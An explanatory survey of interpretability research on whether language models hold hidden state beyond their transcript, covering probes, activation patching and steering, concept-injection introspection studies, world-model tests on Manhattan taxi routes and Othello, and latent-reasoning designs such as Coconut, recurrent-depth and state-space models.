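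Probe results supported this account. The share of final orders that a probe could read rose roughly exponentially with depth, as repeated doubling predicts. In models of the second type, a probe could read parity several layers earlier than the full order.

The researchers also used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. They ran the model on two sequences that differed only in the first step. During the second run, they replaced one layer's activations for the opening stretch of the sequence with those from the first run. If the answer switched to that of the first run, the copied activations contained the information that determined it. The stretch they had to copy to switch the answer grew exponentially with layer depth, because the effect of the first step had already moved to later positions. They found no evidence that the models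 simulate the shuffle one step at a time. They note that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of the two algorithms.

The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that learned the associative algorithm generally handled longer sequences better, but both types were nearly perfect up to roughly the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly. A model can therefore track the objects through a sequence of 100 steps but fail to do so through a much longer one. It is also unknown whether language models use either method to follow a story.

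### Good directions from an incoherent map

Correct predictions are poor evidence that a model represents the underlying situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh ignores the state of the board. But any column with space left is a legal move, so on a board with 1,000 rows, the model predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

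They proposed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different situations and checks whether the model allows the continuations that tell them apart. For the distinction test, precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

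The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues turned the street network into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained three transformers on routes written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The first learned from shortest paths, the second from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and the third from random walks. The first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

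| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe reads the location | Compression | Distinction: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% / 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% / 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% / 100% |

Even the best of the three models treated two routes to the same place as different half the time, although the two older measures suggest that all three had learned the city's layout.

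The low distinction scores of the first two models are partly unfair. Training only on efficient routes doesn't teach a model to give legal detours any probability, so it will miss many real differences between places even if it has a good map. The model trained on random walks didn't have this disadvantage, and it scored almost perfectly on distinction but still failed half of the compression test.

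The compression test is also strict. It counts a continuation as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%, and a pair fails if even one continuation is allowed after one route but not the other. A model could therefore fail a pair because a token's probability was 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other.

Two further results suggest that the problem goes beyond a few borderline probabilities. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, which included streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, always leaving a way to reach the destination.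 With 10% of turns replaced, the shortest-path model completed a valid route on 6% of trips, compared with 99% without detours. The random-walk model still succeeded on 51% of trips with 75% of turns replaced.

The same tests, applied to Othello, distinguish two models that had looked similar on the older measures. The model trained on random games did well. The one trained on championship games did not recognise most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and it failed as soon as detours were introduced. In both domains, models trained on aimless moves recovered more of the underlying structure than models trained on purposeful ones, plausibly because good players and taxi drivers explore only a small part of what the rules allow.

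Vafa and colleagues also gave general language models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed only 21% of the compression tests, in which two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. The highest compression score in their table is 53%, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although they give the maximum as 40% in the text.

### Maps that a model builds but doesn't use

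In the taxi experiment, the model learned its map during training. A general language model would have to build a map of a new place from the prompt alone. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether models can do this, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B. They assigned unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the points of a grid or ring. They then gave the model a long list of the words visited on a random walk through the grid, or of random pairs of neighbours on the ring. With enough of this text, the model's activations for the words mirrored the layout. The words' ordinary meanings don't explain this arrangement, so the layout must have come from the prompt.

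Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced this result with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2 13B. They used grids of 16 and 25 words and lines of the same sizes. One of their measures is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

The vector hᵢ is the average activation for word i over a recent stretch of the walk, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E falls as neighbouring words move closer together compared with words in general.

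They then tested whether the models could use this layout. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second, although the layout was about equally clear in their activations in both.

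The model may not need a map to succeed in the first condition. If "sand" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "sand" is a valid answer the next time "apple" appears, so the model can copy it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same grid task, marks where in the text such copying becomes possible.

A second task could not be solved by copying alone. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on grids was about 40%, on the 16-word grid, which is only a little better than guessing without a map of the grid. Lepori and colleagues point out that for a one-step rule, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 33%. For the two-step rule, guessing by elimination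 would score about the same, because the six examples use twelve of the sixteen words and the question uses another, leaving three possible answers.

The models could follow the rule itself. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some scored above 75% on the same grid. Longer walks didn't help, and neither did complete examples of the task shown beforehand. The activations suggest a reason. The layout was less clear for the words in the rule examples, where the model needed it, than for the same words during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert", meaning that a probe can find it but it plays no causal role in the model's answer.

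Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which reason in text before answering, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were close to perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly. When Lepori and colleagues asked them what structure lay behind a walk, the models often recognised a grid of the right size, but they may still have misplaced the words on it. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A reasoning model can also succeed by writing the map down, and anyone with the full log could then read it without a probe.

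An in-context claim can therefore be false even when a probe finds the right structure, and it should specify the task and text length to which it applies. Even a true in-context claim is no evidence for the beyond-transcript claim. The Othello model trained on random games has a board that researchers can read with probes and change with edits, but the model holds no information beyond what the moves determine.

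## Unspoken choices and plans found in activations

In Othello, the board position follows from moves already in the text. Researchers have also found activations that relate to text a model has not written yet, such as the rhyme at the end of a line or the answer to a question. People easily mistake these for hidden state, because the model seems to have made a choice that readers can't see.

The tokens determine such a plan, just as they determine a board position. Suppose a model has read the first line of a couplet, and a probe of its activations identifies "fight" as the next rhyme. A fresh copy of the model computes the same activations from the same text, so the probe finds "fight" again. The plan therefore adds no information to the transcript. Finding it still supports the in-context claim, because the model has worked out something that the text doesn't state.

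The same is true if the model carries the plan forward in its key-value cache while it writes the rest of the line.

### Rhymes planned in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, traced poetry planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to the article *J-Space* (2026). In a later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested a planned rhyme by changing it.

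Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the activations h at one token alters the final activations at that token and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call such content "verbalizable" because the model could put it into words if the occasion arose.

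The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already gave "fight" at the start of the second line. The researchers then swapped the "fight" component of the activations with the "light" component and left the rest alone. The line now ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme also affects words that come before it.

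However, the swap covered every token position, so the experiment doesn't show that the model kept one plan from the start of the line. The model could have worked out the rhyme again at each word.

The same method works for intermediate steps in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which the prompt never names. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some failures may occur because the lens has directions only for single-token words.

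A representation can control one behaviour without affecting another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A swap may therefore seem to have no effect only because the researcher measured the wrong behaviour.

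### Thinking of a sport

One of the experiments closely resembles the guessing games. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens, and the model said "Soccer". When they swapped the representation of "Soccer" with that of "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

The researchers took the reading immediately before the answer, so it shows which word the model was about to say, but not whether the model had secretly settled on soccer when it read the instruction. Shkolnikov's objection about deferred commitment applies here too.

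The lens also found more than one sport. Across 14 categories, its ranking of ten candidate answers correlated with their ranking by the model's next-token probabilities. The activations therefore contain something closer to a ranking than a single choice. The activations just before the answer are the same whether the sampler then draws "Tennis" or "Soccer".

A probe could also find a concept in a form that has little influence on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's activation pattern into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder with equal strength did so in only 5%.

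The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which explains conscious access in the brain as the sharing of information through a workspace that many processes can read. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* According to *J-Space*, the differences they list include the model's lack of autonomous recurrent activity and enduring episodic memory. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say that information is shared within a single pass through the network, and nothing in the comparison requires the model to keep state beyond the tokens.

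### How early an answer settles

The sport experiment looked at one moment, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, followed a model's preference token by token. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The model had to fill in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

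At every position before the verdict, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave to each of the two possible final answers. Their measure is

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A δ of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. A δ of 2 puts "yes" at about 88% if only these two answers count. The model is "committed" from the first position where δ favors its eventual answer by at least 2 and continues to favor it until the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from that position to the verdict. In a second, stricter run, the researchers used templates that a program could always read.

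| Task | Verdict appears at token | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The leads are all positive, but for the even-or-odd tasks they are weak evidence of an unspoken answer. The fourth line of the template already contains the word "even" or "odd", from which any reader can infer the answer. That word comes roughly three or four tokens before "yes" or "no". If the stricter run kept this line, the preference may have settled only after the text had in effect stated the answer.

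The comparison task is a better case. In the main run, the model's preference settled on average about five tokens into the reply, before the model could have written out both sums. In eight runs, the model settled on a wrong answer, on average 19 tokens before giving it.

An early preference may also reverse. In the main even-or-odd task, the favoured answer switched about four times per run. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule that counted the model as committed once δ had passed 2 and kept the same sign for three positions. The rule's answer matched the final verdict in 52% of runs, which is about chance. Rules tuned to each task did much better, but the researchers can identify the moment of commitment only by looking back from the verdict.

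They also tried to change the answer by steering the activations. The strongest steering moved δ by 0.12 on average, but the typical distance to the tipping point was 2.6, and no final answer changed. The steering was too weak to show whether the measured preference controls the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating repeated answers at temperature 0 as evidence of an early choice. If a researcher stops a model halfway through a reply and lets it continue from there, it will give the same final answer every time, because a deterministic model always repeats the rest of its text. This would also happen if the researcher stopped it after the first word, so the repetition isn't evidence that the model had chosen its answer by the halfway point. The same caution applies to a fork test at temperature 0 if every branch gets the same question.

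### Should I walk or drive?

In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Jo looked for an early answer on a question where the model's reasoning should matter. In the prompt, a user wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Letting it reason at length first made little difference.

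Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. Jo asked the oracle whether the model being tested was going to say walk or drive, and did so at six positions: the start of the reply, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the recommendation, just before it, and from the recommendation onwards. The last position was a control, because the text already contains the answer by then.

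In 16 runs that ended in "walk", the oracle's answer was "walk" 6, 8, 9, 12, 10 and 11 times at the six positions. On unrelated prompts about philosophy or recipes, its answer was "walk" in only 4 of 23 cases, so "walk" wasn't just its default answer. The rise from the first position to the one before the recommendation was not statistically significant. Jo describes the activation results as preliminary.

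A larger problem is that in five of the six runs that ended in "drive", the oracle's output just before the recommendation was "walk". Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But readings that are wrong this often don't track the model's upcoming recommendation. They may reflect how the model represents the topic. Jo ruled out the simplest version of this, that the oracle just repeats nearby words, because it favoured "walk" even where both words appeared close by. A similar question that the model reliably answers with "drive" would be a better comparison than recipes.

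The oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. At the control position, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when the question included both options, but in only 2 when Jo asked "What answer is this model going to give?" Failing to find a plan this way is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Choosing between two documents

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The models usually answered from one document without mentioning the other. Even when the prompt asked Qwen3.5-0.8B to describe any disagreement, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 replies.

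The researchers separately averaged the activations of runs that answered from document 1 and runs that answered from document 2, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored new runs by how far their activations lay along it. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen run from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen run from the other. For example, if two document-2 runs score 3 and 5 and two document-1 runs score 1 and 4, the document-2 run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

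In Qwen, the AUROC was 0.994 when the researchers averaged activations over the answer's tokens, and it stayed at about that level when they reversed the order of the documents. They described readings at the end of the prompt and at the first tokens of the reply as "much weaker". A second model, Gemma 3 1B, reached 0.980 near the answer.

The high figures are weaker evidence of an unspoken choice than they look, because they come from when the model is already writing the answer. Once "1989" is in the text, anyone can check which document it came from, and the model's activations may reflect only that same comparison.

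Steering provides better evidence that the direction matters. Adding it to the activations at the end of the prompt and around the start of the answer raised the share of answers from document 2 from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction had almost no effect. In Gemma, steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 for a random direction.

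The choice of document is "hidden" only because it isn't stated in the reply. Both documents are in the prompt, and the models ran at temperature 0, so rerunning a model on the same prompt would give the same choice.

### When a choice forms

At temperature 0, the weights and the prompt determine the whole reply, including which document the model will follow, before the first token appears. In that sense the model has already chosen a document at the end of the prompt, even though the readings there are weak. The choice becomes easier to read later, with a single direction identifying it poorly at the end of the prompt and almost perfectly near the answer. The most likely explanation is that the network does much of the computation behind the choice late, though a more powerful probe might still find the choice earlier.

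With random sampling, the choice can stay open until the sampler draws a token that favours one document.

The timing also depends on the task. Jo cites a 2026 study by Cox and colleagues in which trained probes predicted a model's final answer before it began reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison task, the preference settled within a few tokens, but in the even-or-odd task it kept changing until late in the reply. These results don't support a general rule that models decide first and then invent their reasons.

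### Adding a concept to the activations

When an experimenter alters the activations directly, the tokens no longer determine the model's hidden state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Lindsey altered activations to test whether models can report on what is happening inside them.

Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about [word]" for each of 50 words, recorded its activations after the prompt, and subtracted the average for other words. The remaining vector represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one, adding the vector while the model processed the question and its reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

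Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength for the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect anything.

Injecting a vector for "love" makes the word "love" more likely, so a model asked what it is thinking about might output "I am thinking about love" without detecting anything unusual. A yes-or-no question about whether a thought was injected is a better test, because answering yes requires some internal signal that the model's state is unusual.

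Lindsey tested several simpler explanations:

- The vectors might just make the model say yes. But they didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no.
- The model might claim a detection as a way of getting to talk about the concept. When the prompt also invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.
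- Any disturbance might be enough. Random vectors did sometimes lead to a reported detection, but only when they were much stronger, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials.

The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model seemed to notice the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

Another experiment by Lindsey is closer to a swap test. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. The text was the same in each case, so the model's answer depended partly on results cached from earlier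 tokens, as it did in the experiment with meaningless zones.

### Do the reports depend on self-access?

Later studies reproduced the detection of injected concepts but disagree about what it means. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model played its trained assistant role, which they take as evidence that the ability comes mainly from the later stages of training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts, including one that was absent from the training.

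Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models notice that something is wrong without necessarily knowing what. They found that large open models could detect that a concept had been injected even when they couldn't reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Naming the concept correctly also took more tokens than detecting the injection.

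This fits a simple mechanism that Lindsey also considers, in which the network detects activations that are unusual for the context. That would give the model limited access to its own state, but the rest of its report could still be a guess. Lindsey says only the detection and the name of the concept can be verified, so a model's description of how the injected thought felt may be made up.

Gurnee and colleagues found a case where even a made-up report had a source in the activations. They wrote the start of a reply in which the model claimed to have detected a thought, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant", although they had injected nothing. The lens had already given "elephant" while the model was reading the question. When they added the direction for another word, such as "lightning", to the activations while the model read the question, the model named that word in most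 trials. They measured this at the point where the model names the thought, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can notice one.

The model could report the elephant in its activations, but the elephant came from the prompt, so replaying the prompt will produce it again. The researchers introduced the lightning themselves, and replaying the text alone won't reproduce it.

### What injected state can show

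In the formal statement of the beyond-transcript claim, the added vector is a Z that the tokens don't determine. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in half of all runs, and the model says yes in 20% of those runs and never in the others. An observer who doesn't know Z would expect a yes 10% of the time, which is an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. Knowing whether the concept was injected reduces this to 0.36 bits on average, so Z provides about 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

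This is strong evidence that a model can make some use of state that isn't in its transcript. It also gives researchers a way to check the replay test, since a replay without the injection should produce different probabilities. If the test misses a large injected vector, it would be no good for finding naturally occurring hidden state.

But the result doesn't show that models ordinarily have such state. In normal use nobody adds a vector, so Z is the same in every run and the 0.11 bits fall to 0. The cached "intention" that Lindsey altered is then the network's earlier computation from the text, which a fresh copy would repeat.

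## Experiments on models with recurrent latent state

Lindsey planted hidden state in a model by adding concept vectors to its activations. Some experimental models carry vectors from one step to the next as part of their normal operation, so they might have hidden state that nobody planted. Whether they do depends on what each design carries forward and whether it involves randomness.

### Continuous thoughts

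The best-known design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", from researchers at Meta. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe how it answers a question:

1. The model reads the question and then a special token that switches on latent mode.
2. The last layer produces a vector h₁. The model doesn't turn it into a word, but takes the vector itself as its next input.
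3. The model repeats this step until it has a fixed number of vectors, called thoughts.
4. Another special token switches latent mode off, and the model writes its answer in words.

After three thoughts, the model's inputs are e(x₁), …, e(xₙ), h₁, h₂, h₃, where e(x) is the embedding of token x. The thoughts stay in the context while the model writes its answer, and the model caches their keys and values like those of any other input.

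Hao and colleagues added no noise to the latent thoughts and always chose the most probable token when generating the answer, so a replay that includes the latent steps gives the same thoughts and answer. A replay of only the words would skip the thoughts and could give different probabilities, but the mismatch would come from the missing computation and wouldn't be evidence of hidden information.

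Hao and colleagues trained Coconut from GPT-2. They began with questions and written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with thoughts, one step at a time. They trained the model to predict the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

### Recurrent depth

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does its extra work before each token. It has three parts, P, R and C:

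e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r, and p = C(sᵣ).

P turns the tokens x into vectors e. R runs r times, each time using e to update a working state s. C turns the final state into next-token probabilities p. P and C have two layers each and R has four, so when r = 32 the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, counting repeats.

The model draws a new starting state s₀ from random noise for each token, so the working state doesn't pass from one token to the next, although cached keys and values do. Unlike the sampler's random numbers, this noise helps determine the probabilities, so it counts as a Z in the formal definition. Two runs with the same tokens can therefore be in different states.

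Whether the noise affects the output depends on how quickly its influence fades. The design aims for "path independence", which means reaching the same result from any starting state. If, hypothetically, each repeat halved the distance between two starting states, 32 repeats would shrink it by a factor of about four billion, far below the precision of 16-bit numbers. Geiping and colleagues restarted the model from several states and found that it followed similar trajectories each time.

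On many tokens the state settles at a fixed point, but on some harder ones it enters an orbit. Two runs might follow the same orbit out of step, so a trace of the starting noise could reach the output. Stopping early could also preserve a trace, because the noise has less time to fade. In one experiment, the researchers ended the repeats once the predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing.

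Any surviving noise would probably be as meaningless as the effect of batch size. The model could hold a secret number only if the noise determined the number and the cache preserved it. Training discourages this, because the model has to predict the same text well from any random start.

Replaying the tokens should therefore produce a state close to the original. For an exact match, the tester also has to fix the noise and the number of repeats. The number of repeats also affects later tokens because, with early stopping, they read whatever cache entries the earlier tokens had reached.

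Geiping and colleagues also tried a "warm start", in which each token begins from the previous token's final state. This saved one or two repeats on average. It also passes a latent vector directly from token to token, so a replay has to process the tokens in order with the same setting.

### State-space models

The latent state of a state-space model has a fixed size. In the simplest versions, each token updates it linearly:

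hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ).

The matrix A determines how much of the old state remains, and b adds information from the new token. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) defines the state of such a system as all the information about its past that is relevant to its future. In a language model, the state is a compressed representation of the tokens so far.

A transformer's cache grows with the text and keeps an entry for every token. A model with a fixed-size state has to compress the text, which loses detail, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that such models struggle to copy or recall earlier tokens.

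The update has no noise, so replaying all the tokens restores h, but replaying only the recent ones doesn't. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and each step halves it and adds the new input. The inputs 4, 2 and 6 give the states 4, 4 and 8. Replaying only the 2 and the 6 from 0 gives 7, because it leaves out the 4, which still contributes 1 to the final state.

| Design | What passes to the next token | Does noise enter? | What a replay needs |
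|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts | Tokens, thoughts and cache entries | No | All tokens, with the latent steps |
| Recurrent depth | Tokens and cache entries | Yes, at every token | All tokens and the same number of repeats, plus the noise for an exact match |
| Recurrent depth with a warm start | The same, plus the last working state | Yes, at the start | The same, with the tokens in order |
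| State-space model | One fixed-size state | No | All tokens from the beginning |

### A state that outlives its text

The full history matters when a system keeps its state but loses some of the text. For example, a chat service might run on a state-space model and save only the last 1,000 tokens of each conversation. Two conversations could end in the same 1,000 tokens but have different states, so their next replies could differ. Anyone who had only the saved text would then be right to say that the model keeps something beyond its transcript. Someone with the full log could replay it and would find no extra information in the state. If nobody had kept the log, no one could rebuild the state, even though the full sequence of tokens had determined it.

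The size of the state limits how much it can preserve. A thousand 16-bit numbers hold at most 16,000 bits, enough for about 940 tokens at 17 bits each. In practice a trained model would keep much less, because it has to use the same numbers for its ordinary predictions.

A system from the company Pathway shows how a state can take the place of earlier text. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, gave it visual puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule and the system has to apply that rule to a new grid. It reads the demonstrations D one after another into a recurrent memory S:

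Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ).

It then works on the new grid in a separate latent workspace that draws on S. The memory replaces a transformer's growing cache, and the weights don't change.

In one test, the demonstrations defined an arbitrary exchange of colours, and the system had to apply it to new sequences. It recoloured all 96 correctly, with two to eight colours to remember. Eight colours can be rearranged in 8! = 40,320 ways, so if all were equally likely, the memory could give up to 15.3 bits of information to someone who saw only the new sequence, but none to someone who had also seen the demonstrations.

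Another test had the system sort eight bars by height, using the same 24 inputs but different demonstrations. When the demonstrations contained at most four bars, the system sorted none of the inputs correctly within two attempts. When one demonstration contained eight bars, it sorted 13 correctly. The change in the earlier demonstrations must therefore have caused the difference.

Pathway keeps the memory's size and exact update rule secret. The system also generates and ranks several candidate answers, so outsiders can't verify from the paper that the demonstrations influence the result only through the recurrent memory.

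### What these models can't track

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill et al., 2024) argues that common state-space models are no better than transformers at tracking a changing situation, even though a fixed-size state seems ideal for it. The standard example of such tracking is the shuffled-cups task.

A transformer that combines neighbouring steps, as in the earlier experiments with Pythia and GPT-2, doubles the number of steps it can cover with each layer, so a fixed number of layers can't handle sequences of every length. This doesn't rule out a cleverer method, so the general result, which *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) summarises, relies on complexity theory. Highly parallel circuits in the class TC⁰ can simulate any transformer of fixed depth and common state-space models such as S4 and Mamba. Tracking the 60 even rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any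 problem in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ can't solve, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, then none of these models can track these rearrangements through sequences of every length.

In state-space models, the difficulty comes from the matrix A. According to *M²RNN* (2026), Merrill and colleagues showed that a model can't track rearrangements of five objects if A is the same for every token or if A is diagonal, meaning that it only rescales each number in the state separately. With cups in the order A B C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. Diagonal matrices give the same product in either order. This is only an intuition for why a diagonal A is a handicap, because the term b also depends on the order of the tokens.

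Some models can't track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model can do this with a single number as its state, which starts at 1 and changes sign whenever a 1 arrives. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final minus sign means "odd". *M²RNN* reports a result by Grazzi and colleagues that models whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues, as is typical of Mamba, can't solve this problem. In the one-number case, multiplying the state by a positive number can't change its sign.

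This can be fixed by letting A depend on the token and mix the numbers in the state. A matrix that exchanges the first two entries turns (1, 2, 3) into (2, 1, 3), and a model that applies the right matrix for each swap can follow the cups however many swaps there are. *Olmo Hybrid* notes that some linear models can therefore track state, while older recurrent networks with nonlinear updates do so naturally.

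Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested this in a form closer to ordinary language modelling, writing the rearrangements as lines of code with occasional print statements that reveal the current values. Linear recurrent models with suitable matrices did well, but transformers still failed. When the text didn't fully show the actions, linear models could do worse than nonlinear ones.

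All these results concern the in-context claim, since the swaps in the text determine the order. A model that fails to track the order still passes a state from token to token, but that state doesn't contain the right answer.

### Removing the thoughts

If continuous thoughts help a model answer, removing them should make it less accurate. Much of the research uses ProsQA, a set of puzzles that Hao and colleagues created. Each puzzle contains statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to. The solver has to follow a chain of three to six links and avoid many others that lead to the wrong place.

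Coconut answered 97.0% of these puzzles correctly, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 76.7% for one that answered immediately. Hao and colleagues argue that a thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore many branches in parallel, as in breadth-first search. In one puzzle, the most probable option after the first thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second thought it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87.

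Coconut's control experiments suggest that the training schedule accounts for nearly all of the gain on ProsQA. With the same schedule but identical "pause" tokens in place of the thoughts, the model scored 96.6%, and with nothing in their place it scored 95.5%. The thoughts seemed to matter more on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, where Coconut scored 34.1%, against 24.1% with pause tokens and 21.6% with nothing.

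Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the thoughts from models that had already learned to use them. Besides Coconut, they tested CODI, which learns its thoughts by imitating the activations of a model that reasons in words. They also trained the pause-token control and a version of Coconut with a mixed schedule, which sometimes jumps to other training stages. All the models started from GPT-2.

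| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Removing Coconut's thoughts hardly affected its accuracy on ProsQA, but on arithmetic it lost most of its accuracy. The arithmetic loss overstates how much the thoughts contributed, because Coconut was trained to answer after thoughts, and removing them also put it in an unfamiliar situation. Without thoughts it scored 7.7%, while the model that Hao and colleagues trained to answer immediately scored 16.5%.

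The mixed-schedule model did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, probably because its training kept returning to stages with written reasoning, so it could write out the steps instead. It scored 39.1% without them, close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 model that Aswal and colleagues trained to reason in words.

To address the problem of unfamiliar inputs, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained each model to answer immediately, reason in words or use latent thoughts, so all three modes had the same training data. On ProsQA and a similar logic task, using latent thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering immediately.

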